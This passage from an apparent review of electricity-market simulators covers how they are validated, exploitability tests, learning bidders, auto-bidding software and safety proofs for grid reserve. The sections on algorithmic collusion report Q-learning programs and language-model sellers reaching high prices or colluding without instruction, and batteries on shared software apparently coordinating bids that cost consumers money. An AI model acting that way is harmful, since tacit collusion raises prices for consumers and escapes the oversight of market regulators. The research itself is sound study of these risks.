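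LEAR, a purely statistical model that predicts tomorrow's prices largely from recent ones, did much better, with a mean absolute error of about €4.30 over the same four years. The comparison is a little unfair, because LEAR starts from recent prices while the simulator has to calculate them from costs. But LEAR contains no firms and still predicted prices more accurately than the best simulator, so accurate prices are poor evidence that a simulator's firms are realistic.

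Watermeyer and colleagues combined a cost-based model with statistical corrections and tested its forecasts using only information available before each day's auction closed. Their model and LEAR both made their largest errors in the cheapest fifth and the most expensive fifth of hours. The combined model also gives probabilities. In peak hours, the price exceeded the model's 95 per cent level 6.3 per cent of the time, when it should have done so 5 per cent of the time. To estimate δ, the error in a model's probabilities, a verifier would need this kind of measurement for offers rather than prices, and for much rarer events.

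Researchers often don't test their simulators on held-out data. *Is electricity storage systems in the Netherlands indispensable or doable?* (2021) tuned some of its parameters to Dutch prices from 2016 to 2018 and evaluated the fit on the same three years. The simulated prices stayed within the range of the real ones, but a model that never produced an extreme price would also pass that test. The paper describes the study as exploratory, and the check is adequate for that purpose.

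The best-documented test of agents that learn comes from New Zealand. Young, Poletti and Browne (2014), in *Can agent-based models forecast spot prices in electricity markets?*, applied a modified Roth–Erev learning rule to a 19-node version of the country's network. They report that the model closely followed weekly prices at those nodes once it accounted for stored water. When a line failure made one agent an effective monopolist, the agent exploited that position, as theory predicts.

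Poletti's *Market Power in the NZ wholesale market 2010-2016* later applied the same approach to seven years of prices. Much of New Zealand's power is hydroelectric, so the results depend heavily on the value the model assigns to stored water. Poletti based this value on how full the lakes were compared with their usual level. One version of the model used the recorded lake levels, and the other calculated them from the inflows and the water that the simulated firms had used. The table gives each year's average price in New Zealand dollars per megawatt-hour, and how far each version's price was above or below it.

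| Year | Actual price | Error with recorded lake levels | Error with simulated lake levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 60.1 | −4.1 | +5.4 |
| 2011 | 63.1 | −5.0 | +4.7 |
| 2012 | 84.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2013 | 65.9 | −6.8 | −13.6 |
| 2014 | 76.7 | −16.4 | −13.0 |
| 2015 | 69.1 | +1.2 | −12.1 |
| 2016 | 56.6 | −8.8 | −6.7 |
| Average | 68.0 | −5.8 | −5.1 |

Poletti prefers the second version, partly because its seven-year average is slightly closer to the actual price. However, its annual prices are less accurate, with an average error of $8.00 compared with $6.10 for the first version. Its errors partly cancel in the seven-year average because it is too high in two years and too low in the other five. His better reason is that the first version is inconsistent. When he made its firms bid at cost for comparison, they used more water than the strategic firms, and the lakes would eventually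 have run dry. Comparing average prices does not reveal this flaw, which would be serious in a safety model.

Random starting values also matter. Poletti found they make little difference when the model simulates a single period, but the second version simulates 4,380 periods a year in sequence, and each period's water use affects the next. His graph comparing 2011 prices with the simulation shows the run with the best random seed. A verifier working in advance can't know which seed will be best.

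### California again

Sueyoshi and Tadiparthi (2008), in *Why Did the California Electricity Crisis Occur?*, used a multi-agent simulator to explain the price rise between May 2000 and January 2001. They report an estimation accuracy of 91.15 per cent. This measures how closely the simulator reproduced already known prices, so it is not evidence that the simulator could have forecast the crisis before it began.

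They then attributed 40.46 per cent of the price increase to higher production costs, 17.85 per cent to what they call traders' greediness, 5.27 per cent to higher demand and 3.56 per cent to market power. They did not identify a cause for the remaining 32.86 per cent. On this account, production costs and demand together raised prices more than twice as much as greediness and market power did. Sueyoshi and Tadiparthi point out that this contradicts Joskow and Kahn.

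The simulator's result doesn't refute the earlier studies, though it also looks very different from that of Borenstein and colleagues, who attributed 59 per cent of the increase in spending between the summers of 1999 and 2000 to market power. The two studies measured different things over different months. The unexplained third of the simulator's result is also large enough to close most of the gap, since greediness, market power and the unexplained part add up to about 54 per cent. Borenstein and colleagues' estimate is more informative because it rests on the costs of particular plants and doesn't depend on separating greediness from market power, which are hard to tell apart in a profit-seeking firm.

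A simulator can match market prices closely without showing what caused them. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since forward contracts can bring back withheld power but can't make fuel cheaper.

### The same prices from different firms

Different models can produce the same result through different mechanisms, a problem modellers call equifinality. The models can then disagree as soon as conditions change.

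Suppose that in the toy system with three 400 MW plants, customers use 600 MW and the operator requires 200 MW of reserve. Two modellers each fit a simulator to a year in which no plant failed and the price was always €60. The first modeller's agents use a Roth–Erev rule, learn only from their own earnings, and settle on offering all their power at €60. The second modeller's agents use Q-learning and can also see whether a rival's plant is out. They make the same offer on ordinary days, but the modeller also trained them on simulated failures, in which each learned to hold back 150 MW for a neighbouring market that pays more on such days.

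Both simulators match every price and bid in the year, and testing them on another year without failures wouldn't distinguish them either. They differ when one plant fails. In the first simulator, the two remaining firms offer 800 MW, which leaves a reserve of exactly 200 MW. In the second, they offer 500 MW, which is 100 MW less than customers need.

The two versions of Poletti's model are a milder case from a real market. They use the same learning rule and differ only in how they treat water. Their average prices over seven years are less than a dollar apart, but their 2015 prices differ by more than $13. The two equilibrium models that Willems and colleagues fitted to German prices had the same problem.

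A model can follow market prices without including strategic firms. *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026) simulated Europe's power system from 2020 to 2024, including the energy crisis, by finding the cheapest way to run it. In its two better configurations, the median error in weekly prices across 24 countries was 20 to 26 per cent. That is too large for trading, but the model still captured much of the movement in prices from costs and demand alone. Part of an agent-based simulator's fit to real prices therefore comes from costs and demand, whether or not its agents bid like real firms.

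To choose between the two toy simulators, a researcher would need bids from a day when a plant had failed, or an independent reason to prefer one learning rule, because more data from ordinary days wouldn't distinguish them.

### What has changed since 2008

*A critical survey of agent-based wholesale electricity market models* (Weidlich and Veit, 2008) found that hardly any paper explained its choice of learning rule. In Bunn and Oliveira's model of the British market, agents ranked ten markups by expected reward and chose the best one about 75 per cent of the time. They used only the ranking, so they were equally likely to choose the best markup whether its expected reward was one pound or a million pounds higher than the next best.

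Weidlich and Veit also found that some papers left out parameters or the number of runs, which made the results impossible to replicate. Most models omitted transmission limits, and most did not let agents withhold capacity explicitly. Researchers usually reduced each simulation to one final price and seldom examined volatility or price spikes. Many papers gave no information about validation against data. Weidlich and Veit knew of only one team, Macal and North, that had described validating a model with several techniques.

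Some of this has improved. AMES and ASSUME are open source, so others can rerun and inspect them. Detailed networks are also more common. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of test markets for learning agents, includes a model of Australia's national market with 151 generating units and a year of recorded demand.

The criticism of learning rules still holds. The twelve studies from 2010 to 2025 that Xu and colleagues list use variants of Roth–Erev, several kinds of Q-learning and a range of neural-network methods. Models also still often omit capacity withholding. In the day-ahead market in *PowerMarketJax*, for example, each unit chooses its price markup but always offers its full capacity. Validation has improved least. Young and colleagues wrote in 2014 that few researchers had tested a realistic model against real data, and Xu and colleagues report that most studies still rely on checking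 whether the training results level off.

Researchers have compared simulators with theory for longer, and the early results were mixed. Weidlich and Veit report that Bower and Bunn tested their simulator of the British market under conditions for which economists can calculate the price. The simulated price was very close to the theoretical price under monopoly and under perfect competition. With two firms, the results were as follows, in pounds.

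| Pricing rule | Simulator | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant earns the same price | 262.10 | 257.50 |
| Each plant earns its own bid | 279.39 | 340.00 |

The simulator's result was within 2 per cent of the theory under the first rule but 18 per cent below it under the second. Using it to compare the two rules would have given a difference of about £17 instead of £82. Most real electricity markets have a few large firms, so good results for a monopoly and for perfect competition are weak evidence that the simulator would be accurate for real markets.

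### Looking for a better bid

Xu and colleagues estimated exploitability by testing how much each agent could gain by changing its own bids. They used this measure because nobody can calculate the equilibrium of a realistic market to compare with the simulation.

They trained ten generators on a standard test network with 39 nodes, including line limits, start-up constraints and ramping limits. Prices and profits settled after about 200 rounds of training, and training continued to round 1,000. They then took one agent at a time, froze the other nine agents' strategies, and retrained that agent to earn as much as it could against them. The last step was to compare the agent's new profit with its old profit over the same demand:

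gain = profit after retraining − profit before retraining

Agent 9 had the largest gain, with its profit rising 1.266 per cent, from $201,244 to $203,792. The average gain across all ten agents was about 0.20 per cent. Xu and colleagues concluded that the simulation was close to a Nash equilibrium and that the remaining error was too small to distort comparisons between market rules.

Xu and colleagues scored six of the ten agents as zero in that average and called them non-exploitable, although retraining had lowered the profits of all six. Agent 4's profit, for example, fell from $143,990 to $140,142. A best response can never earn less than the agent's existing strategy, because the agent could keep that strategy, so the six retrained strategies were not best responses. These results show only that this learner did not find an improvement.

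The positive results also give only a lower bound on exploitability. If retraining finds a strategy that earns $2,548 more, the agent can gain at least that much, and a better search might find more. A verifier needs an upper bound, because it has to rule out large gains.

In the other experiment by Xu and colleagues, where they could calculate the best possible profit, their learner finished 3.26 per cent below it. If the retrained agent 9 fell short by the same proportion, its best response would earn about $210,700, and its true gain would be 4.7 per cent instead of the measured 1.266 per cent. This is only an illustration, since the two markets differ. The error could be much larger with older bid formats. The learner that sorted its prices finished 31 per cent below the best profit. Retraining it in the same way might well leave its profit unchanged, and the test would then give an exploitability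 of zero for an agent that could raise its profit by 45 per cent.

*How Satisfactory Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods Simulate Electricity Market Dynamics?* (Harder, Mitridati and colleagues, 2024) compares learned bidding with bi-level optimisation, which chooses a firm's bid while accounting for how the market will clear in response. The optimisation supplies an upper bound on the firm's profit, and the paper applies it to a case with 150 power plants. If a firm earns $100,000 and could earn at most $103,000 against its rivals' present bids, its exploitability is at most 3 per cent. Retraining and optimisation together would give a range that contains the firm's true exploitability.

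Even an exact figure would cover only the changes that the test allows. Xu and colleagues' agents can't withhold capacity, so the test can't detect whether a firm would gain by withholding it. The test also changes only one agent's strategy at a time. In one of the markets in *PowerMarketJax*, a single nuclear unit can't move the price by raising its offer, because more expensive plants are almost always needed to meet demand. The price rises only if several nuclear units raise their offers together. If one company owned those units and the modeller treated each as a separate agent, every agent could have an exploitability of zero even though the company could profit by raising the offers together.

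A small gain for one agent can also have a larger effect on the rest of the market. When agent 7 switched to its retrained strategy, it earned $531 more, but the other nine agents together earned about $17,800 less. Xu and colleagues point out that this loss was only about 1 per cent of the market's total profit, but it was more than 30 times the gain included in the exploitability score. The score also doesn't measure reserve.

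Closeness to equilibrium is a sensible test when comparing market rules, because the researcher wants to know what competent firms would do under each rule. It can be the wrong test when predicting how actual firms behave. Most of the Texan firms that Hortaçsu and Puller studied captured less than a fifth of their possible gain. A firm that captures a fifth could earn five times as much by switching to its best response, which is an exploitability of 400 per cent. A simulator that reproduced those firms accurately would therefore fail the test badly. A simulator with an exploitability of 1 per cent would model much better traders than the real firms, and would count power that those firms never offered.

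## Do the models still predict well when the market or the bidders are new?

A new AI controller would change which bids are profitable, and firms would need time to work out how. The best evidence on how long such learning takes comes from Britain, which opened one of its balancing services to competitive bids in November 2005. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) follows the bids for six years.

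### A new market for frequency response

In frequency response, the operator, National Grid, takes control of a running plant and adjusts its output within seconds to keep the frequency near 50 Hz. Before the change, plants had to provide this service at a fixed price of about £1.70 per megawatt-hour. RWE, one of the largest generators, proposed letting firms set their own prices. National Grid objected that regulations fixed how much response it had to hold, so it could not buy less if firms raised their prices. The regulator dismissed the objection, and the payment doubled within a year.

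Under the new rules, a firm bid one price for each generating unit for the entire next month, and National Grid paid each unit the price its firm had bid. National Grid didn't always choose the cheapest units, because some plants can adjust their output more precisely than others and congested power lines can prevent some from being used. It published the bids, so firms could study their rivals' bids.

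The set of competing firms and the amount of response National Grid needed changed little until mid-2009, so Doraszelski and colleagues could attribute most earlier changes in bids to learning. They divide the six years into three phases.

In the first 16 months, the average price rose from £3.10 to £7.20. Some firms experimented, some copied others, and some left their bids unchanged for months. Three large power stations bid so high that they priced themselves out of the market. *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium* (Pakes, 2018) reports that Drax, which eventually earned the most from the service, raised its bids only after hiring someone to manage them. Drax's head of energy management recalled that "to some extent it was guess work".

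The price fell to £4.80 between March 2007 and May 2009. Two stations cut their bids sharply and took sales from Drax, which then cut its own bid. In late 2007 Drax raised its bid for two months, saw that no rival had done the same, and lowered it again.

From June 2009 to October 2011, the price stayed between £4.30 and £5.10, close to the Nash equilibrium, even though fuel prices rose and National Grid nearly doubled its purchases of response under separate contracts. Firms could therefore adjust quickly to moderate changes, but only after three and a half to four years of monthly bidding. The price was still more than three times the estimated average cost of £1.40. Doraszelski and colleagues looked for collusion in three ways and found little evidence of it.

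### Predicting bids while firms learn

An equilibrium model assumes that each firm knows how its rivals will bid. In fictitious play, a firm instead expects its rivals to bid as they have in the past, and chooses the most profitable bid on that assumption. The firm gives the latest month's bids a weight of 1, the previous month's δ, the month before that δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. If a rival has bid £7, £6 and £5 in successive months, the firm expects £5 on average when δ is 0, about £5.57 when δ is 0.5, and £6 when δ is 1.

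Prices move gradually when each firm expects its rival to repeat last month's bid. Suppose two firms start at £7, and each firm's most profitable bid is £2 plus half of its rival's bid. Both bid £5.50 in the first month, £4.75 in the second and about £4.38 in the third. An equilibrium model would predict the equilibrium price, £4, from the first month.

Firms also had to find out how National Grid would respond to higher prices. In adaptive learning, a firm estimates this from the data published so far and updates its estimate each month. Over the six years, a 1 per cent increase in a unit's bid reduced its share of sales by about 1.6 per cent. A firm that underestimated this response would have bid too high.

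The researchers made two kinds of prediction. A one-month prediction starts from the bids firms actually made in earlier months. A multi-month prediction starts in March 2007 and feeds the model's own predicted bids back into it, so errors can build up. In the two-firm example, suppose both firms bid £6.50 in the first month instead of the predicted £5.50. The one-month prediction for the second month is then £5.25, while the multi-month prediction is still £4.75.

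The table shows the average error in the predicted price, in pounds per megawatt-hour. The equilibrium model doesn't start from past bids, so it has only one prediction for each month.

| Model | 2007–09, one month | 2007–09, multi-month | 2009–11, one month | 2009–11, multi-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expect last month's bids and know demand | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Firms expect last month's bids and learn how demand responds to price | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
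| Firms weight all past bids equally and know demand | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Equilibrium, with demand known | 0.53 | – | 0.17 | – |

While prices were falling, the simplest learning model's error was £0.33, compared with £0.53 for the equilibrium model. Once bids had settled, the two models did about equally well. This is good evidence that a learning model can be more accurate than an equilibrium model after a change of rules, but the modeller has to choose the right learning model. Having firms learn about demand improved the multi-month predictions in the middle phase and made them worse in the late phase. When firms in the model also had to learn how overall demand varied from month to month, the one-month error in the middle phase rose to £1.29, much higher than the equilibrium model's.

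The models also predicted individual bids less accurately than the average price. In the middle phase, the typical error for a single bid (the root mean square) was about £1.12 for the simplest learning model and £1.20 for equilibrium. The learning model's bid error was only 7 per cent lower than that of equilibrium, while its price error was 38 per cent lower.

No one could have made these predictions in 2007, because the researchers estimated costs from the bids of 2009 to 2011, estimated most features of demand from all six years, and used the record of how much each unit ran. They also did not try to fit any of the models to the first 16 months, because the models don't allow for experimentation. A verifier would most need predictions for the months just after a change, but the researchers did not measure the models' error for those months.

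Firms lost little profit by learning slowly. Pakes reports that perfect knowledge of rivals' bids and of demand would have raised profits by only about 3.5 per cent on average, although most firms' bids were around 15 to 20 per cent away from the most profitable ones. These firms would have looked close to equilibrium on the exploitability test over the six years, even though the price more than doubled and then fell by a third.

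The study provides little evidence about how much response was available. Units sold no response in about a quarter of the monthly observations, sometimes because of maintenance, and the researchers left out bids above £23, which they treated as a way of opting out. National Grid could call on any unit at any time in this market, so a high bid mainly cost the company money. In markets where firms can also decide how much to offer, their experiments could leave the operator short of response.

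### Software that bids every five minutes

British firms could change their bids for frequency response once a month. In Australia's main electricity market, each firm sets ten prices the day before. It can then change how much power it offers at each price for each of the day's 288 five-minute periods, until shortly before dispatch. Daily energy bids rose from 5,000 in 2021 to 30,000 in 2025, largely because of batteries, according to the analysts Modo Energy (2025).

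The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) reports in its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) that auto-bidding now accounts for the vast majority of rebids by batteries and renewable plants. The AER uses the term auto-bidding for software that decides things such as a bid's timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention.

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes how battery bidding programs work. The owner enters the battery's contracts, how far it may charge and discharge, and how much risk the owner will accept. The program combines these with market data and price forecasts, calculates what the stored energy might earn later in the day, and submits the bids. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity for which Eschenbaum could identify the provider.

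Automated bidding needn't involve a program that learns. AFMA, an industry body, says auto-bidders typically follow human-written rules for particular conditions and don't use AI. This may change, and in March 2026 the AER asked the industry how it uses AI in bidding (AER 2026).

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Learning algorithms can reach high prices without an agreement between firms. Suppose two firms choose a high or a low price in each round. Each earns 8 if both choose high and 5 if both choose low. If they differ, the firm with the low price earns 10 and the other earns 2. If there were only one round, each firm would earn more with the low price whatever its rival did, so both would choose low.

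If the firms meet repeatedly and remember the last round, they can earn more. Suppose both follow the rule "choose high if we chose the same price last time, and low otherwise". A firm that undercuts its rival gains 2 now but loses 3 in the next round, when both choose low. They then return to the high price. If the firm values next-round profit at 90 per cent of current profit, that loss is equivalent to 2.7 now, so undercutting doesn't pay.

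An algorithm can learn such a rule by trial and error if its observations include past prices. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their simulated markets, Q-learning programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they didn't communicate and nobody had instructed them to collude.

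High prices alone don't prove collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that some researchers attribute certain high prices to individual algorithms failing to compete rather than to coordination. In electricity markets, a full power line can also give one firm local market power.

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tried to separate these causes. They trained four generators in 18 versions of a seven-node market. Line limits raised prices substantially. They then picked three suspicious cases and forced one generator to make its most profitable bid against its rivals' latest bids. In two cases, the rivals lowered their bids, which reduced the generator's profit, and later returned to their old bids. In the third, the rivals did not do this, so market power from the network was the likelier explanation.

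They also retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit. The punishments disappeared, but bids did not fall consistently. So the network probably accounted for part of the high prices, even in the two cases that looked like collusion. A single-round equilibrium model could include the network's effect, but it would miss how agents react when a rival changes its bid.

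The training time is a serious objection to applying these results to real markets. Each version ran for 100,000 rounds, which would take 347 days in a five-minute market, 11 years in an hourly one and 274 years in a daily one. Demand and costs also stayed constant, which made it easier for the agents to settle into a pattern. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then have learned to respond to simulated rivals. The experiment also did not test withholding, because the agents could change only how steeply their prices rose with output.

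Market design can make collusion easier or harder. A staff paper from AEMC, the commission that makes the Australian market's rules, considers that market vulnerable to collusion because a few large firms sell an identical product, compete every five minutes and can see a lot of information about each other. It also argues that paying every accepted plant the same price carries less risk of collusion than paying each plant its own bid. The Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA) expects competition from new batteries to limit prices at peak times.

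### Competing batteries with the same software

Eschenbaum looked for coordination in real Australian bids from 2025 and 2026. He estimated what each battery's stored energy would be worth later, then calculated what would have happened if the battery had offered more power at the market price. Suppose the change would have earned the battery's owner another $60, but lowered the price and cost other owners using the same software $80. An owner who cared only about its own profit would have made the change. If the battery didn't offer the extra power, its bids are consistent with giving the other owners' profits at least 60/80, or 0.75, of the weight given to its owner's profit.

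The estimated weight was close to 1 during the evening peak when one provider ran about 30 to 70 per cent of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30 per cent, there was no sign of the effect. Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 comparable groups of batteries on different software, and none explained the bids as well. He estimates the cost to consumers at about A$5.5 million a year.

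This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but indirect. It depends on his estimates of the value of stored energy, covers only two providers, and can't show why the software produced these bids. Batteries that share software can also bid in similar patterns because they react to the same forecasts, even when each owner is pursuing only its own profit.

A safety proof must account for the bids moving together, whatever the reason. Suppose ten batteries each hold back power in 5 per cent of evening peaks. If they decide independently, three or more hold back at once in about 1 per cent of peaks, and all ten almost never do. If the same software makes them react alike, all ten hold back in 5 per cent of peaks. A verifier that assumed the owners bid independently could badly underestimate the risk of many batteries holding back at once.

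AEMC is also concerned that self-learning software might seek profit by pushing the power system to the edge of its safe operating range. None of these experiments tests for that.

### Language models as traders

Language models can bid without thousands of practice rounds. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten households with spare solar power and ten that wanted to buy it. The utility would always buy power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sell it at 20 cents. GPT-5 mini received these two prices and the results of its last ten rounds, then recommended a bid.

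The language-model agents traded successfully from the first round. A simple learning program, which usually repeated its most profitable past bid and sometimes tried a random one, needed about 40 rounds to trade as much. When the researchers raised both utility prices by 7 cents without letting the programs retrain, the learning program did worse than random bidding, while the language model did about as well as before. The comparison favours the language model, because its prompt contained the new prices, while the learning program had to discover them. But it shows how badly a program can perform when the rules change after its training.

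When all 20 households used the language model, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents over 100 rounds and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues compare this with an equilibrium of 15 cents, but when supply and demand are equal, any price between 10 and 20 cents can be an equilibrium. If everyone else bids 18 cents, a buyer who offers less or a seller who asks for more won't trade. The rise is therefore weak evidence of collusion but a problem for forecasting, because equilibrium theory can't predict where the price will stop.

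In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found that language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit increased it.

A modeller might also use language models to stand in for human traders in a simulator. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating a classic experiment with human traders that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each know only their own price limit, and in theory they should make six trades at $2.00. The table shows the fifth and last round, with the language models' results averaged over ten runs. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage.

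| Traders | Trades | Average price ($) | Price spread (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 2.03 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 2.13 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 1.82 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 2.24 | 28.1 |

People came much closer to the equilibrium price than any of the models. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time until the round ended, which prevented many profitable trades. The smallest model came closest to human behaviour, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute for a person. Struski and colleagues recommend checking such simulations against human data. They also warn against treating high prices as proof of collusion, since their agents often missed the competitive price anyway.

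### Is known software easier to model than a human trader?

If a verifier has a bidding program's code, it can find out what the program would do in conditions that have never occurred, whereas no amount of past data gives it the same access to a human trader's intentions. In the toy system with three 400 MW plants, suppose the third firm's program offers 400 MW unless the forecast price in a neighbouring market exceeds €80, in which case it offers only 250 MW. If the forecast has never been that high, a model fitted to past bids would predict 400 MW every time. A verifier that read the code would find the 250 MW offer, which breaks the reserve rule, before it was made.

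Some of the necessary records may already exist. The AER bulletin says that automatic logs of each bid's inputs, decision logic and outputs would meet its record-keeping requirements. Such logs could help verifiers check that the program running in the market is the one they analysed. But the bulletin has no legal force, and the logs would cover only decisions the program has already made.

A bid also depends on more than the code. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) says that a human trader often triggers a rebid by changing a setting, and the software then carries it out. Fluence sells bidding software and was arguing against a rule that would make firms disclose automated rebids, so it had an interest in stressing the human role. But Modo Energy found that batteries with the same auto-bidder can get very different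 results, partly because of conditions at each site.

A verifier would need the programs of all the important bidders, because simple rules can interact badly. AEMC gives the example of two Amazon booksellers selling the same textbook. One program set its price at 1.27 times the average of its competitors' prices, and the other at 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. With only these two sellers, the price rises by about 27 per cent each time both programs update. It eventually reached $23 million. A verifier could have predicted this rise only by knowing both rules.

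Firms could give their code to a verifier confidentially, but publishing it might make collusion easier. AEMC points out that rivals can more easily anticipate and trust a predictable program. Eschenbaum found that after Australia began publishing more about how much energy batteries held, bids from batteries with the same software moved together more closely.

Software that learns is harder to verify because it changes after the verifier has checked it. The operator could require firms to turn off learning and submit each new version for approval. Even a fixed version of a language model may give different bids in response to the same prompt, so the verifier would need to bound the probability of a dangerous bid.

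Fixed rules with published logic are the easiest case, but a trader can still intervene. In the toy system, the trader might lower the threshold from €80 to €60 on the morning of a shortage. A proof that used yesterday's setting would then predict 400 MW when the program offered 250 MW. To avoid this error, the verifier would have to check every setting the trader could enter.

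## Can a safety guarantee rest on bounds on behaviour instead of predictions?

A safety proof can check every setting a trader could enter, using a set of possible behaviours in place of a predicted bid. The proof then doesn't depend on the firms' contracts or on which equilibrium they have reached, but it does depend on how wide the set is.

The toy system with three 400 MW plants, 900 MW of load and a 200 MW reserve rule is safe exactly when the firms together withhold at most 100 MW. If each firm may withhold up to 5 per cent of its plant's capacity, the total can't exceed 60 MW and the reserve stays at 240 MW or more. At 10 per cent, the total can reach 120 MW, so the reserve can fall to 180 MW and the proof fails.

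A wide set requires the operator to hold more backup or refuse some dispatches. To make the 10 per cent set pass, it could keep 20 MW of its own backup outside the market. Refused dispatches are easier to overlook. Suppose a neighbouring region requests 80 MW. If the firms offer everything, the controller can send it and still have 220 MW of reserve. But under the 5 per cent set the verifier can approve only 40 MW, so the controller refuses half the request, though on most days the refusal is unnecessary.

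### Every bid the rules and the plant allow

The widest set allows every offer from 0 to 400 MW and requires no assumption about the firms' motives. But it includes the case in which all three firms offer nothing, so the operator needs 1,100 MW of backup to cover the whole load and the reserve.

Market rules can narrow the set of possible behaviours. If every firm must offer at least 380 MW, the 5 per cent calculation applies and the proof holds, provided that firms obey the rule in substance and their plants work. Some Texan firms met a similar requirement only nominally. One breakdown removes 400 MW, four times what the rule can tolerate, so a real verifier would have to add breakdowns to the withheld total.

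Operators could also limit prices. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) proposes a ceiling on each battery's bid price, set high enough that honest bids fall below it with a chosen probability. This would restrain economic withholding, in which a firm offers power at a price too high for the market to accept. It would do less to secure reserve, because operators can already call on expensive offers, and a ceiling does not make firms offer capacity they have kept out of the market.

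### Bids that a profit-seeking firm could defend

A bid is strictly dominated if some other bid would earn the firm more whatever its rivals did. No profit-seeking firm should make such a bid. Its rivals can work this out too, which may rule out some of their own bids, and so on. The bids that survive every round of elimination are called rationalizable. Each is a best response to some belief about rivals who reason in the same way. They include every bid made in a Nash equilibrium. They also include bids that firms might make when they expect different equilibria, which a proof over every equilibrium would not cover.

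MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on imperfect competition, works through the elimination for Cournot firms. With the demand line used earlier (*P* = 200 − 0.1*Q*) and a constant marginal cost of $20, a firm's best output is 900 MW minus half of what its rivals produce, so it should never produce more than 900 MW. If it has one rival, that rival won't exceed 900 MW either, so the firm should produce at least 450 MW. The rival should then produce at most 675 MW, and further rounds converge to 600 MW, the Nash equilibrium.

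With two rivals, the process stops after one round. The rivals might produce 900 MW each, which would push the price down to $20 and make producing nothing the firm's best choice, so every output from 0 to 900 MW survives. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, proved this result for three or more firms with linear demand and constant costs, and *On the Dominance Solvability of Cournot Games* (1995) gives a more general version for markets with enough firms.

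Marginal cost that rises with output can change the answer. If marginal cost is 20 + 0.1*q, as in the earlier three-firm market, a firm's best output is 600 MW minus a third of its rivals' total output. With three firms, elimination narrows each firm's range to 200–600 MW, then to 200–467 MW, and eventually to the equilibrium of 360 MW. Adding a fourth identical firm lowers the equilibrium price, but elimination then stops at 0–600 MW, so the guarantee is lost.

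In the toy system, where each plant's marginal cost is €50 and the price cap is €500, the elimination achieves little. A firm can always sell 100 MW at the cap, so offering less than that is strictly dominated. But offering 100 MW at €500 is not strictly dominated, because it is a best response if both rivals offer all their power at €50. If each of the three firms expects its rivals to do so, they offer 300 MW in total for a load of 900 MW.

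The result reverses under the slightly stronger assumption that every firm sees at least a tiny chance of a shortage. A firm that offers its other 300 MW at €500 never earns less by doing so, and it earns more if its rivals fall short. Every firm therefore offers 400 MW, and the rule holds with 100 MW to spare. Bernheim notes that leaving out such an offer isn't strictly irrational, but it requires complete certainty about what rivals will do, which is implausible.

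That is a fragile basis for a proof. If keeping a spare megawatt ready costs €1 an hour, a firm gains by offering it only if the firm expects to sell at the cap in more than one hour out of 450, or about 19 hours a year. Firms would also sell the power in a neighbouring market if it paid more. Many small firms may not reason this far.

### Bids that cost the firm little

A proof could allow for mistakes by covering the set of bids that earn nearly as much as the best response. The modeller picks the largest loss, relative to that response, that a firm would accept. Unlike the previous set, this one requires knowing the firm's costs and having some account of what its rivals will offer.

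Suppose the price is €60 and no firm can affect it. A firm that sells all 400 MW makes a profit of €4,000 an hour, and loses €10 of that for each megawatt it withholds. The share of profit it gives up therefore equals the share of capacity it withholds, so the rule holds if no firm gives up more than 8.3 per cent of its profit.

That allowance would exclude nearly all the Texan firms, though an economist might consider it generous, since Hortaçsu and colleagues found only one firm that earned more than half of its potential gain. If the toy firms may give up half their profit, each can withhold 200 MW and the offers total 600 MW. A set wide enough to include a firm that captured only a fifth of its potential gain, which was more than most Texan firms managed, would include offers of 80 MW from each plant. In such a market, an allowance wide enough to cover real behaviour would therefore also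 include blackouts.

The amount of profit a firm loses also doesn't determine how much power is missing. A firm can lose half its profit by offering too little power, or by offering all of it at too high a price, which leaves the reserve intact. If the price falls to €50, the firm loses no profit by withholding power, so even a bound that allows no lost profit lets it withhold any amount.

The table compares the sets. A negative reserve means offers fall short of the load. The profit rows assume a fixed price above cost.

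| Behaviour set | Most each firm may withhold (MW) | Lowest reserve (MW) | Backup needed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offer the plant allows | 400 | −900 | 1,100 |
| Strictly dominated offers removed | 300 | −600 | 800 |
| Up to half the profit given up | 200 | −300 | 500 |
| Up to 10% of the profit given up | 40 | 180 | 20 |
| Up to 5% of the profit given up | 20 | 240 | 0 |

### Learning from weak assumptions

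Economists already use weak assumptions of this kind to interpret past bids. *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) studies auctions in which bidders call out rising prices. The standard model treats each bidder as holding down a button until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. But real bidders raise the price by more than they need to, stay silent or stop early. Haile and Tamer assumed only that bidders don't bid more than they are willing to pay, and don't let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat.

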